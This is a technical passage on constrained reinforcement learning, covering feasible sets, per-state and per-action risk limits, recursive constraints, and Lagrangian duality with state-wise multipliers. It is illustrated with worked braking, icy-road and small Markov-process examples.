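At 20 m/s, every distance above zero is in the safe set, but only distances of at least 40 metres are in the largest feasible set. A policy that never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 80 metres to stop, so its feasible set is smaller. At 60 metres it will crash, although a policy that brakes hard enough would not. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) also distinguishes being safe now from being in a policy's feasible set. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the final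 policy's feasible set to equal the largest one, so that the policy is safe wherever safety is possible.

These sets depend on which constraint has to hold and for how long. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes the feasibility of states from that of policies, and initial feasibility from endless feasibility. Ma and colleagues define feasibility by the limit on V_C, so a looser limit enlarges the feasible region.

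If no violation may ever occur, random events shrink the largest feasible set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) finds the dangerous states by starting with the unsafe states and repeatedly adding any state in which every action might lead to a state already on the list. An action counts as safe only if it has no chance, however small, of leading to a state on the list. If the road might be slippery enough to reduce braking to 2 m/s² throughout, a car at 20 m/s needs 100 metres to stop instead of 40.

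The UCMDP has a similar problem because its limit applies to every state that can be reached with positive probability. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. At 20 m/s this makes an infeasible state reachable, so the pair limit forbids that speed. The car could go no faster than √(2 × 5 × 30), or about 17 m/s. If the pedestrian could step out at any distance, the car could not move at all. A practical version of the UCMDP therefore needs a rule for infeasible states.

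### Three ways to treat infeasible states

One option is to exclude infeasible states. Ma and colleagues do this by applying the limit only to starting states from which some policy can meet it. The same change would make the UCMDP more sensible. The pedestrian's sudden appearance would no longer break the limit by itself, but the possible crash would still count towards Q_C in earlier states. Driving at 20 m/s would be acceptable if that risk were small enough, and the car could not escape the limit by steering into an infeasible state.

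Excluding infeasible states from the limit leaves the car unprotected once it is in one. In Ma and colleagues' braking task, the goal apart from safety is to brake as little as possible. At 20 m/s with the obstacle 30 metres away, the limit no longer applies, so the best policy under their formula is to crash without braking. Full braking would reduce the impact speed to √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s and the impact energy to a quarter. Their algorithm does better than the formula because it does not distinguish infeasible states and applies the limit everywhere. The multipliers in infeasible states grow without bound, so safety eventually outweighs reward there.

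Yu and colleagues write the aim of acting as safely as possible into the objective. From feasible starting states, the policy maximises reward while keeping V_h, the size of the worst violation, at or below zero. From infeasible ones, it ignores reward and minimises V_h. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same split for learning from recorded data.

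This works only if the safety measure h distinguishes bad outcomes from worse ones. If h assigns 1 to every crash, crashing at 10 m/s is no better than crashing at 20 m/s, and braking helps only by delaying the crash. The measure would have to include the impact speed. With such a measure, this approach is better than exclusion because it gives the policy a sensible objective in states where the limit cannot hold.

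*FAWAC* (2024), another method for recorded data, allows a tolerance. It counts a state as feasible if some policy can keep V_C at or below a budget κ, instead of requiring zero cost. This helps when a crash is possible but not certain. With a crash cost of 1 and κ = 0.01, a road with a small risk of brake failure can still count as feasible. The tolerance does not help the car 30 metres from the obstacle, which is certain to crash, unless κ is so large that it permits certain crashes elsewhere. *FAWAC* therefore also uses exclusion, applying its limit only to the feasible states in the data.

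### Learning the largest feasible set

For a simple braking car, a formula gives the largest feasible set. In most tasks the program has to learn it. Yu and colleagues start from the fact that the worst violation from now on is either the present one or the worst one from the next state s′ onwards:

V_h(s) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}.

This holds for any policy, if the next state follows with certainty from the present state and action. For the safest possible policy it becomes

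V_h*(s) = max{h(s), the smallest V_h*(s′) that any action can achieve}.

The largest feasible set is the set of states where V_h* ≤ 0. In practice, the learning target is a discounted version, (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}, which ensures convergence but gives the exact set only as γ approaches 1.

Learning V_h* directly would produce a policy that always chooses the safest action, so the car would brake even with 200 metres to spare. Yu and colleagues wanted a policy that drives normally inside the feasible set and brakes hard only at its edge. They therefore learned V_h for a policy that is also trained to maximize reward, and used a multiplier network to enforce V_h ≤ 0.

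They prove that any policy that meets this constraint is safe on the whole largest feasible set, provided training can start from every state in that set. If every training run instead starts at 20 m/s with at least 80 metres to spare, the gentle policy that brakes at 2.5 m/s² meets the constraint in every run, and nothing forces it to learn the harder braking needed at 50 metres.

Yu and colleagues first tested the method on an object with limited acceleration that must keep its position and speed within bounds. Standard numerical software can compute the true set for this problem, and the learned set matched it closely. They then trained a simulated drone to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. The drone never broke the limit and followed the circle accurately wherever the limit allowed. A method with a single multiplier on cumulative cost earned more reward but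 broke the limit. A method based on a control barrier function, a hand-designed measure of safety, stayed within the limit but treated any vertical movement as unsafe, so the drone only flew sideways.

The results concern the finished policy. Early in training, the method caused more violations because it explored the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, dispense with the multiplier. They measure safety with a margin g, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The *safety value* of a policy is the smallest margin it will ever have from a given state. Leaving out discounting, their joint value is

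joint value = min{reward now + expected joint value afterwards, safety value}.

The safety value caps the joint value. If an action leads to a violation later, its safety value is negative, and no amount of reward can raise its joint value above that. Where the safety value is the lower of the two terms, the policy chooses actions mainly for safety, so it needs no separate objective near the edge of the safe set.

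Rao and colleagues also allow for an adversary that sees each action and then picks the worst disturbance. Their version of the largest feasible set, the *viability kernel*, contains the states from which some policy can stay safe against every disturbance. For problems small enough to solve with a table, and under further assumptions, they prove that learning converges to a policy that never leaves this set and earns the highest reward possible within it.

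One of these assumptions is that the margin is multiplied by a large factor, so that the cap does not cut off reward in safe states. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1 per step, the factor must be at least 101 divided by the smallest safety value that any of the safe policies has in the set. If that value is 0.1, the factor must be at least 1,010. If it is zero, no finite factor is guaranteed to give the best policy. The researchers warn that large factors can make learning unstable, so in practice they tune the factor by hand.

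In tests on 11 simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances, with 1,500 runs per task, a neural-network version of the method had an average cost per run of at most 0.03 in every task. The single-multiplier method PPO-L, with its limit set to zero, had average costs between 0.25 and 153. The new method also earned more reward than PPO-L in eight of the 11 tasks. The few remaining violations are consistent with the theory, which no longer guarantees safety once a neural network replaces the table.

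Unlike a UCMDP, this formulation has no ε to allow a small risk. A driver with a 0.005 chance of crashing on a dry road would have to slow down there too, however large the reward for speed.

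## How the stronger limit changes the optimisation problem

An ordinary CMDP has one constraint for each kind of cost, while a UCMDP has one for each reachable state-action pair. A task with 1,000 states and ten actions in each can therefore have up to 10,000 constraints, and a task with continuous states can have infinitely many.

Each constraint also needs its own data. Suppose the limit is a crash risk of 0.01, the true risk is 0.01 in every state, and a program has recorded 10,000 trips. Its estimate of the average risk has a standard error of about 0.001. But if one trip in a thousand starts in a given state, the program has only about ten records for that state, and the standard error there is about 0.03, three times the limit. The rare states, where the stronger limit matters most, are therefore the hardest to check.

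The constraints depend on the policy, because the limit applies only to the state-action pairs that the policy can reach. On an icy road, driving fast has a Q_C of 0.05 whatever the driver does on other trips, so no policy could meet a limit of 0.01 on every pair, reachable or not. Restricting the limit to reachable pairs solves this, because the limit then doesn't cover fast driving on ice for a driver who never does it. It does cover it for a driver who goes fast on one icy trip in a million, and that driver exceeds the limit by 0.04. Such a small change in behaviour would hardly affect the average cost, but it can make a policy that met every pair limit break one by a wide margin.

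Even when the list of constraints stays the same, whether an action meets its constraint can depend on what the policy does afterwards.

### An action that is safe once but not every time

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) give an example in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with states 1 and 2, a goal and a failure. In state 1 the policy chooses between actions L and R. L leads to the failure with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3, and R swaps these probabilities. State 2 offers no choice, and leads back to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to the goal with probability 0.3.

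Each step has a reward of −1 until the episode ends at the goal or the failure, and rewards have a discount factor of 0.95. The policy therefore maximises its total reward by finishing quickly, and L is the quickest way to finish because it usually leads straight to failure. R is worth considering only because of the limit, which requires the probability of ever reaching the failure to be at most 0.85 from every state. Failure has a cost of 1 and costs are undiscounted, so Q_C is the probability of failure and ε is 0.85.

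If the policy always plays R, its failure probability from state 1 satisfies V_C = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 × V_C, which gives 0.59. Playing L once and R from then on gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.59 = 0.82, which is within the limit. But if the policy always plays L, V_C = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × V_C, which gives 0.89.

*Policy iteration* is a standard method that evaluates the current policy, switches each state to the action that now looks best, and repeats. With a limit, the natural version picks the action with the highest reward among those whose Q_C is within the limit. In this example it never settles:

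| Round | Current policy | Q_C of L | Q_C of R | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always R | 0.82 | 0.59 | Always L |
| 2 | Always L | 0.89 | 0.73 | Always R |
| 3 | Always R | 0.82 | 0.59 | Always L |

L passes the test in round 1 because Q_C measures the risk of playing L once and R afterwards. But after L, the process returns to state 1 with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and a policy that has switched to L plays it again on every return. The extra risk takes the policy over the limit.

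Without a limit, policy iteration does not have this problem, because an action that improves the reward when played once also improves it when played every time. With the limit, L still has the higher reward and the higher risk under every policy, but the policy determines whether L's risk is above or below 0.85. The same loop occurs for any limit between 0.82 and 0.89. If the limit is below that range, L always fails the test, and if it is above, L always passes.

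Lee and colleagues warn that the problem is easy to miss in practice. With some learning settings, the alternation looks like ordinary random noise, especially when the program approximates Q_C instead of storing it in a table.

They wanted a deterministic policy because it is easier to explain, and the only deterministic policy within the limit is always R. Randomised policies can do better. If the policy plays L with probability q, its failure probability from state 1 is

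V_C = (0.3 + 0.4q) / (0.51 + 0.28q).

A state limit requires this to be at most 0.85, so q can be at most about 0.82. A pair limit applies to L itself, whose Q_C is 0.7 + 0.21 × V_C. That is at most 0.85 only if V_C is at most 0.71, so q can be at most about 0.32.

| Chance of L in state 1 | V_C in state 1 | Q_C of L | Expected discounted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (breaks both limits) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.59 |
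| 0.82 (best under the state limit) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 0.32 (best under the pair limit) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 2.41 |
| 0 (best deterministic policy) | 0.59 | 0.82 | 2.99 |

Policy iteration cannot find either of the two policies in the middle, because it chooses a single action in each state.

### Remembering failed tests

Lee and colleagues stop the alternation with *recursive constraints*. The program keeps the result of every test, and an action stays available only if it has passed all of them. L passes in round 1 and fails in round 2, so the program drops it and plays R from then on.

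In ordinary learning, the early estimates of Q_C are close to random, so this rule could permanently drop a good action because of a bad estimate. The full algorithm therefore starts with the probability of failing within one step, which does not depend on the policy's later choices. It then lengthens the horizon one step at a time, each time using the results for the previous horizon. In the example, the estimated risk of L is 0.7 for horizons of one and two steps, 0.847 for three and four, and 0.878 for five, at which point the algorithm drops L. The set of available actions can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing, leaving an ordinary problem without a limit.

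The algorithm is more cautious than it needs to be because it never restores a dropped action, even if a later change elsewhere makes that action safe. For example, it might drop a fast road from a car's options because the car's policy still drives recklessly at the junction where the road ends. The car then cannot use that road even after the policy has learned to slow down at the junction. The algorithm also reuses risk estimates from the previous horizon to save computation. These estimates are typically too high because the policy at that horizon had fewer restrictions.

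Lee and colleagues compared their algorithm with a simple method that had no memory of failed tests, using a grid with a cliff where half of all moves went in a random direction. For a wide range of limits around 0.8, the simple method wrongly estimated that its policy was safe, and its values had not converged after 50 iterations. The algorithm with recursive constraints showed no violations or switching after 15 iterations with a horizon of 15 steps.

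In a sequel, *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), the same researchers first tried a stricter rule. In a state within the limit, the policy may switch only to actions whose Q_C is no higher than the current policy's V_C there. They proved that under this rule the risk never rises in any state between rounds, and that the process settles after finitely many rounds.

This rule is more cautious than recursive constraints. Suppose the limit in the two-state example is 0.95, so that a policy that always plays L is well within it. A program that starts with R still rejects L, because L's risk of 0.82 is higher than R's 0.59.

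*Adaptive hysteresis* relaxes the rule by using different thresholds for dropping and readmitting an action, much as a thermostat does for switching off and on. An available action stays available as long as its Q_C is within the limit. A dropped action can return only if its Q_C is also no higher than the current policy's V_C. With a limit of 0.85 and both actions available at first, the program tries L, finds a risk of 0.89 and drops it. Once the program is back at R, L's risk is 0.82, which is within the limit but above the 0.59 now required, so L is no longer readmitted. With a limit of 0.95, L is never dropped.

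Lee and colleagues report that this approach produces less cautious policies than the other two methods. They call it a heuristic, though, and their convergence proof covers only the stricter rule.

### Averaging two safe policies can give an unsafe one

The average cost is linear in the occupancy measure (*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, 2024), so if two policies meet an average limit, the policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between theirs also meets it.

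This fails for a state limit. In a small example with no discounting, half the episodes start in state A and half in state C. At A the policy can end the episode or go to B at a cost of 0.05. C always leads to B, at no cost. At B the policy chooses between a risky action with a cost of 0.1 and a safe one with no cost, and then the episode ends. The limit on V_C is 0.1 in every state.

One policy always goes on from A and takes the risky action at B half the time, so its cost from A is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. Another goes on from A two thirds of the time and always takes the risky action at B, so its cost from A is 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.1. Both meet the limit everywhere.

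We can average their occupancy measures by counting visits per episode. The first policy reaches B in every episode and takes the risky action in half of them. The second reaches B in five sixths of episodes and always takes the risky action there. An episode therefore averages 11/12 visits to B and 2/3 risky actions, so the averaged policy takes the risky action on 8/11 of its visits to B. The same calculation at A gives a 5/6 chance of going on.

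| Policy | Goes on from A | Risky at B | V_C at A | V_C at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes on | 1 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Averaged occupancy | 5/6 | 8/11 | 0.1023 | 0.0727 |

The averaged policy's cost from A is 5/6 × (0.05 + 8/11 × 0.1) = 0.1023, which breaks the limit.

The average cost over all episodes is still correct at 0.0875, halfway between the two original averages of 0.075 and 0.1, but the cost is divided differently between episodes from A and episodes from C. Suppose instead that a coin toss at the start of each episode decided which of the two original policies to follow. Among episodes from A that reach B, 60% would be following the more careful policy, because it continues to B more often, compared with only half of the episodes from C. The averaged policy does not depend on a coin toss or a starting point, so it behaves the same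 way at B in every episode, which makes it slightly too risky for episodes from A.

The formulas show the same thing. Let u be the expected number of times per episode that the policy goes on from A, and v the expected number of risky actions. The average cost is 0.05u + 0.1v, which is linear. The cost from A is

V_C(A) = 2u × (0.05 + 0.1v / (u + 0.5)),

which is not linear, because finding the policy's behaviour at B means dividing risky actions by visits.

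Paternain and colleagues' proof that CMDPs have no duality gap uses this kind of averaging, so it does not carry over to limits on every reachable state. The gap may still be zero there, as it is for an ordinary CMDP, which is also non-convex when written in terms of the policy.

The pair limit has the same difficulty. The policy that is always risky at B breaks a pair limit of 0.1, because its Q_C for going on from A is 0.15. But a policy that always stops at A and is always risky at B meets the limit. So does the policy that always goes on from A and is risky at B half the time. Averaging the occupancies of these two policies gives a policy that goes on from A half the time and is risky at B two thirds of the time. Its Q_C for going on is 0.05 + 0.067 = 0.117, which is again above the limit.

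The pair limit can also keep a learning algorithm at a worse policy. Suppose going on and the risky action each earn a reward of 1. Always stopping at A and always taking the risky action at B earns 0.5 per episode on average, whereas always going on from A and taking the risky action half the time at B earns 1. To reach the better policy, the algorithm must halve the probability of the risky action at B before it can start going on from A. That first step cuts the average reward to 0.25, so an algorithm that accepts only small improvements within the limit keeps the first policy.

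A step limit keeps the problem convex. If it caps the expected immediate cost of each state-action pair at w, it forbids every pair whose cost exceeds w, whatever the policy. Each forbidden pair adds the equation d(s, a) = 0 to the linear programme, and the average of two occupancy measures that satisfy these equations also satisfies them. A looser step limit, which caps each state's immediate cost averaged over the policy's actions, is also linear, because it requires the sum of d(s, a) × (c(s, a) − w) over the actions in that state to be at most zero.

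A step limit is simple because it ignores how costs add up. In the example, a step limit of 0.1 allows both going on and the risky action, although an episode that includes both has a total cost of 0.15.

### When one policy is best from every state

Without a limit, a single policy is best from every starting state. This follows from Bellman's principle that, after any step of a best plan, the rest of the plan is best from the state reached. *Dynamic programming* relies on this principle to solve a problem backwards, one state at a time. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that the principle does not generally hold under constraints, so many approximation methods for unconstrained problems do not apply directly.

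If the limit applies only to the starting state, the best policy can depend on where the episode starts, as the two-state example shows. Always playing L has a failure probability of 0.62 from state 2, so it is allowed there and earns more than R. From state 1 its failure probability is 0.89, which exceeds the limit, so R has to be used in episodes that start there. Lee and colleagues used this example in their sequel to prove that a *uniformly optimal* policy, one that is best from every state, does not always exist.

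Applying the limit to every reachable state removes this conflict but not all others. State 1 is reachable from state 2, so L is no longer allowed from either. In the example with A, B and C, again with a reward of 1 for going on and 1 for the risky action, the best policy from A always goes on and takes the risky action half the time, for a reward of 1.5. The best policy from C always takes the risky action, for a reward of 1. No memoryless policy can be best from both A and C, because the two require different behaviour at B.

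A policy that remembers where it started earns 1.25 on average and keeps the expected future cost within 0.1 throughout every episode. The best memoryless policy under the state limit earns 1.17. In an ordinary CMDP, by contrast, memory never increases the best reward.

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, uses a more general form of memory, in which the state includes a budget for expected future cost. With each action, the policy also sets a budget for every possible next state. The immediate cost plus the average of these new budgets must not exceed the current budget. From A, with a budget of 0.1, the policy can use 0.05 to continue and reach B with 0.05 left. From C, it reaches B with 0.1. B with a budget of 0.05 and B with a budget of 0.1 are now different states, so dynamic programming works again.

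The drawback is that a budget can be divided in many ways. McMahan shows that even one step of the calculation is as hard as the knapsack problem, the NP-hard problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Rounding the budgets gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of limits. It finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limits, while exceeding each limit by at most a chosen tolerance. These limits apply to whole episodes, and a state limit would also require every budget to be at most ε.

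Chang (2025), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming With Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, considers only deterministic policies without memory. Chang studies under what condition a single such policy is both feasible and optimal from every state, and whether dynamic programming can find it, a question that had been open for about three decades. The partial answer is that every finite problem of this kind contains a smaller one that has such a policy.

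The construction starts from a *reference policy*, whose expected cost from each state serves as the limit there. In each state, Chang keeps only the actions that satisfy

c(s, a) + γ × (expected V_C of the reference policy at the next state) ≤ V_C of the reference policy at s.

Taking such an action and then following the reference policy incurs no more cost than following the reference policy throughout. Any policy that uses only these actions also incurs no more cost than the reference policy, from any state. This avoids the problem in the two-state example, where taking L was acceptable once but not repeatedly. Lee and colleagues' stricter rule uses the same test.

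No constraint is left to enforce on the remaining actions, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process and has a policy that is best from every state. That policy may have a lower return than the best policy for the original problem, because the test can reject actions that some feasible policy could use.

The result also depends on the reference policy. In the example with A, B and C, if the reference policy always goes on and is never risky, its cost is 0.05 from A and zero from B and C. The test then rejects the risky action, and the best remaining policy earns 1 from A and nothing from C. If the reference policy always stops at A and is always risky at B, the test rejects going on, and the best remaining policy earns nothing from A and 1 from C. Each of these remaining policies is the best possible from every state under the limits set by its own reference policy, but neither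 is best from every state when the limit is 0.1 everywhere.

Chang also repeats the test, using each new policy as the next reference. The cost never rises in any state and the reward never falls, but the process can stop before it reaches the best policy. Another version updates the policy only at the system's current state, so the system can improve its policy while running without ever raising the expected cost from any state. Both versions require the transition probabilities.

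A UCMDP has the same limit ε in every state, whereas a reference policy's cost usually varies from state to state. Chang suggests looking for a reference policy whose costs are close to the required limits. Replacing the reference costs in the test with ε gives c(s, a) + γε ≤ ε, or c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)ε. This is the step limit that guarantees the pair limit, so among the policies that obey it, at least one is best from every state. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it allows an expected cost of only 0.01 per step, which would rule out both continuing from A and taking the risky action at B.

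## The Lagrangian dual with a multiplier for every state

A UCMDP has a limit for every reachable state-action pair, so its dual has a multiplier for each of these pairs. The multiplier sets the penalty for risk, which can therefore be high on an icy road and zero on a dry one.

### Deriving the dual

The pair limit requires Q_C(s, a) ≤ ε wherever d(s, a) > 0. To write this as a constraint on every pair, let 1[d(s, a) > 0] equal 1 for reachable pairs and 0 for all others. Then the limit is

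1[d(s, a) > 0] × (Q_C(s, a) − ε) ≤ 0 for every s and a.

If the policy never reaches a pair, the left side is zero and the constraint holds whatever Q_C is. The next step gives each constraint a multiplier λ(s, a) ≥ 0 and subtracts the priced violations from the reward:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ 1[d(s, a) > 0] × λ(s, a) × (Q_C(s, a) − ε), summed over all s and a.

As with a single multiplier, the dual maximises L over policies for fixed multipliers, then minimises the result over the multipliers. If there are several kinds of cost, each pair has one multiplier for each kind.

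Zhou and colleagues then replace the indicator with the visit frequency:

L̃(π, λ̃) = J_R(π) − Σ d(s, a) × λ̃(s, a) × (Q_C(s, a) − ε).

Replacing the indicator with the visit frequency admits no extra policies, although they call it a relaxation. The visit frequency is positive exactly where the indicator is 1, so d(s, a) × (Q_C(s, a) − ε) ≤ 0 is equivalent to the original constraint. For a fixed policy, the two Lagrangians are equal when λ̃(s, a) = λ(s, a)/d(s, a) on every reachable pair, so the change only rescales the multipliers. It helps because the sum becomes an average over visited pairs, which a program can estimate from recorded experience without listing every state.

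But the scale changes with the policy. If the policy visits a pair half as often while λ̃ stays fixed, the effective multiplier d × λ̃ also halves.

Ma and colleagues rescale similarly for their state limit, but weight each state by μ(s), the probability that a trip starts there. Because μ doesn't depend on the policy, the same rescaling works for every policy. They prove that if the rescaled dual problem has an optimal policy and multipliers, that policy also solves the original problem. In practice, however, their algorithm draws states from stored experience, so the weights change with the policy.

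### The multipliers for dry and icy roads

In the driving example, 10% of trips are icy, driving fast earns 1, and its crash risk is 0.005 on a dry road and 0.05 on ice. Let f be the chance of driving fast on a dry road and q the chance on ice. Under a state limit of 0.01, the Lagrangian is

L = 0.9f + 0.1q − λ(dry)(0.005f − 0.01) − λ(ice)(0.05q − 0.01).

The risk on dry roads never reaches the limit, so λ(dry) = 0. On ice, L changes with q at the rate 0.1 − 0.05λ(ice). If this rate is positive, L is highest when the driver always goes fast, which breaks the limit. If it is negative, L is highest when the driver never goes fast, which gives up reward that the limit allows. The best policy goes fast on one icy trip in five, so the rate must be zero, which gives λ(ice) = 2. The highest L is then 0.9 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.92, the same as the best reward under the limit.

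The multiplier is again the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit loosens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this rate a shadow price. The multiplier for ice is 2, so loosening the limit there from 0.01 to 0.011 raises the best reward by 2 × 0.001 = 0.002.

After rescaling, the multiplier is 2/0.1 = 20. This is the reward gained per unit of crash risk on an icy trip, where driving fast adds 1 to the reward and 0.05 to the risk. It does not depend on how often the road is icy, whereas the multiplier before rescaling shrinks as ice becomes rarer.

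| Share of icy trips | λ(ice) before rescaling | λ̃(ice) after rescaling | Trips needed to learn λ̃(ice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 20 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 20 | 500,000 |

The last column assumes that λ̃(ice) starts at zero and rises after each icy trip by the size of the violation, 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. It then reaches 20 after 500 icy trips, however rare they are. Rescaling keeps the multiplier for a rare danger from vanishing, but learning it still takes more trips in total when the danger is rarer.

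One multiplier is not enough in the ambulance version of the example, where driving fast adds 400 to the reward per unit of risk on ice and 200 on a dry road. A single multiplier would have to be at least 400 to slow the driver on ice and at most 200 to keep the driver fast on dry roads. With separate multipliers, λ̃(ice) is 400 and λ̃(dry) is still zero.

Under the pair limit, driving fast on ice exceeds the limit by 0.04 however rarely the driver does it. The icy part of L̃ is

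0.1q − 0.1q × λ̃ × 0.04 = 0.1q(1 − 0.04λ̃),

where λ̃ is the multiplier for driving fast on ice. The other three pairs are within the limit and have multipliers of zero. Any λ̃ of at least 25 brings the dual value down to 0.90, the best reward under the pair limit. At exactly 25 every q gives the same L̃, and above 25 the best choice is q = 0. No single value is the right price, because loosening the limit a little gains nothing. The reward stays at 0.90 until ε reaches 0.05, then jumps to 1.

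With the indicator in place of the visit frequency, the icy part is 0.1q − 0.04λ for any q above zero, and zero at q = 0. A multiplier of at least 2.5 makes q = 0 optimal, but a learning algorithm that follows the gradient from a positive q would push q up to 1. The penalty is the same for one fast trip in a million as for constant speeding, so L rises with q at the rate 0.1 however large λ is. The moving scale is useful here because, with visit frequencies, the rate is 0.1(1 − 0.04λ̃). This is negative for any λ̃ above 25, so following the gradient brings q down to zero.

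### Checking the published gradients

Zhou and colleagues write L̃ as the average of Q_R − λ̃(Q_C − ε) over visited state-action pairs. This replaces the expected return J_R with the average of Q_R, which is a different quantity. If the car behind the lorry overtakes with probability 1/11, J_R is 5. The car spends 55% of its discounted time behind the lorry, where the average Q_R is 5, and 45% on the open road, where Q_R is 10, so the average of Q_R over visited pairs is 7.25.

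The average is different because it counts later rewards repeatedly. A reward at step t is part of Q_R at that step and at every earlier step, so its total weight is (1 − γ)(t + 1)γ^t instead of γ^t. This can change which policy looks best. With γ = 0.9, an immediate reward of 1 gives a return of 1, while a reward of 1.05 one step later gives 0.945. Averaging Q_R over visits reverses the order, giving 0.1 for the immediate reward and 0.189 for the later one.

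The reward part of their policy gradient is still correct because two errors cancel. It averages Q_R(s, a) × ∇log π(a | s) over visited pairs, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. By a standard theorem, this average is the gradient of J_R up to a constant factor. It would be the gradient of the averaged Q_R only if visits and future rewards did not change with the policy.

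They do not cancel for the penalty. When the policy changes, the penalty changes in three ways:

- The policy takes different actions in the states it visits.
- It visits different states.
- Q_C changes in earlier states, because it depends on what the policy does later.

The published gradient contains only the first effect. That makes no difference in the driving example, where each trip has one decision, but it can lead to a poor policy in a longer task.

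In the earlier example with states A, B and C, going on from A has a cost of 0.05, the risky action at B has a cost of 0.1, each earns 1, and ε is 0.1. The best policy under the pair limit always goes on and takes the risky action half the time, for a reward of 1.

Suppose training starts with a policy that always goes on at A and always takes the risky action at B. Going on has a Q_C of 0.15, so its multiplier rises. The risky action has a Q_C of exactly 0.1, so its multiplier stays at zero. At B, the published gradient therefore rewards the risky action without penalizing it, and the policy stays risky. At A, going on earns 2 in total and exceeds the limit by 0.05, so the policy stops choosing it once its multiplier passes 40. Training ends with a policy that stops at A, is always risky at B, and earns 0.5.

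The full gradient also includes the effect of risk at B on Q_C at A. With that term, the policy takes less risk at B as soon as the multiplier at A exceeds 20, and there is still a reward for continuing.

The paper's gradient for the multipliers has a smaller problem. The multiplier for one state-action pair and one kind of cost should rise in proportion to d(s, a) × (Q_C(s, a) − ε). The printed formula averages over all pairs and adds up all kinds of cost, so taken literally, it would move every multiplier by the same amount. It is probably shorthand, and Zhou and colleagues' algorithm replaces the learned multipliers with a formula anyway.

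### Complementary slackness, state by state

*Complementary slackness* means that a multiplier is zero wherever its constraint is not binding. With a state limit, it applies to each state separately:

λ(s) × (V_C(s) − ε) = 0.

On dry roads V_C is 0.005, below the limit, and the multiplier is zero. On ice V_C is exactly 0.01 and the multiplier is 2.

The condition follows from a zero duality gap. For the best permitted policy, L is its reward plus the sum of λ(s) × (ε − V_C(s)), and no term in that sum is negative. If the gap is zero, L at the optimal multipliers cannot exceed the reward, so every term must be zero. The argument fails if the gap is positive. Ma and colleagues say they assume a zero gap for simplicity and point to their experiments as evidence that the multipliers remain informative without that assumption.

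Their version of the condition has two cases: a zero multiplier with V_C below the limit, or a positive multiplier with V_C at the limit. But the multiplier can also be zero when V_C is at the limit. For example, if driving fast on a dry road had a risk of exactly 0.01, V_C would be at the limit, but the limit would not reduce the reward. The conditions that Zhang and colleagues prove for their augmented Lagrangian multiplier network allow this case because they require only that the product be zero.

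For the pair limit, the product also includes the visit frequency: d(s, a) × λ̃(s, a) × (Q_C(s, a) − ε) = 0. Driving fast on ice has a multiplier of at least 25 and a Q_C 0.04 above the limit, but the product is still zero because the driver never does it. So under a state limit, a positive multiplier means that the state is exactly at the limit, while under a pair limit it can also mean that the policy avoids the action.

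Complementary slackness gives no information when costs are never negative and the limit is zero. V_C is then zero in every state that meets the limit, so its product with the multiplier is zero whatever the multiplier's value. Zhang and colleagues use such a limit, so they cannot identify the states close to danger from slackness alone.

### Weak duality and a worked gap

For any multipliers, the highest L over all policies is an upper bound on the best permitted reward, just as with a single multiplier. This is *weak duality*, and it holds for both forms of the UCMDP dual, even without convexity. In the driving example, the bound is 0.96 with a multiplier of 1 on ice, 0.92 with a multiplier of 2, and 0.93 with a multiplier of 3.

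*Strong duality* means that the duality gap is zero. It can fail for state limits, as a variant of the A, B, C example shows. Let going on from A cost 0.15 and earn 10, and leave everything else unchanged. If the policy goes on with probability g and is risky at B with probability r, then

J_R = (10g + gr + r)/2 and V_C(A) = g(0.15 + 0.1r).

V_C can never exceed 0.1 at B or C, so only the limit at A matters. The best memoryless policy goes on two thirds of the time, is never risky, and earns a reward of 3.33. A policy that is always risky could go on only 40% of the time and would earn 2.7.

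Let λ be the dual multiplier at A. The Lagrangian is linear in g for fixed r and in r for fixed g, so one of the four deterministic policies always maximises it.

| At A | At B | L | L when λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Safe | 0.1λ | 3.0 |
| Stop | Risky | 0.5 + 0.1λ | 3.5 |
| Go on | Safe | 5 − 0.05λ | 3.5 |
| Go on | Risky | 6 − 0.15λ | 1.5 |

A smaller λ raises the third value and a larger one raises the second, so the lowest bound is 3.5. The duality gap is 3.5 − 3.33 = 0.17. Slater's condition holds, since a policy that always stops and is always safe meets every limit with a margin of 0.1, but the gap remains.

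Choosing between two policies at random at the start of each episode would achieve 3.5. With probability 2/3, the agent would follow the policy that goes on and is safe, and otherwise the one that stops and is risky. V_C(A) would then be 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.1, as required. A memoryless policy cannot do this, because it would have to be safe at B after coming from A and sometimes risky at B after coming from C.

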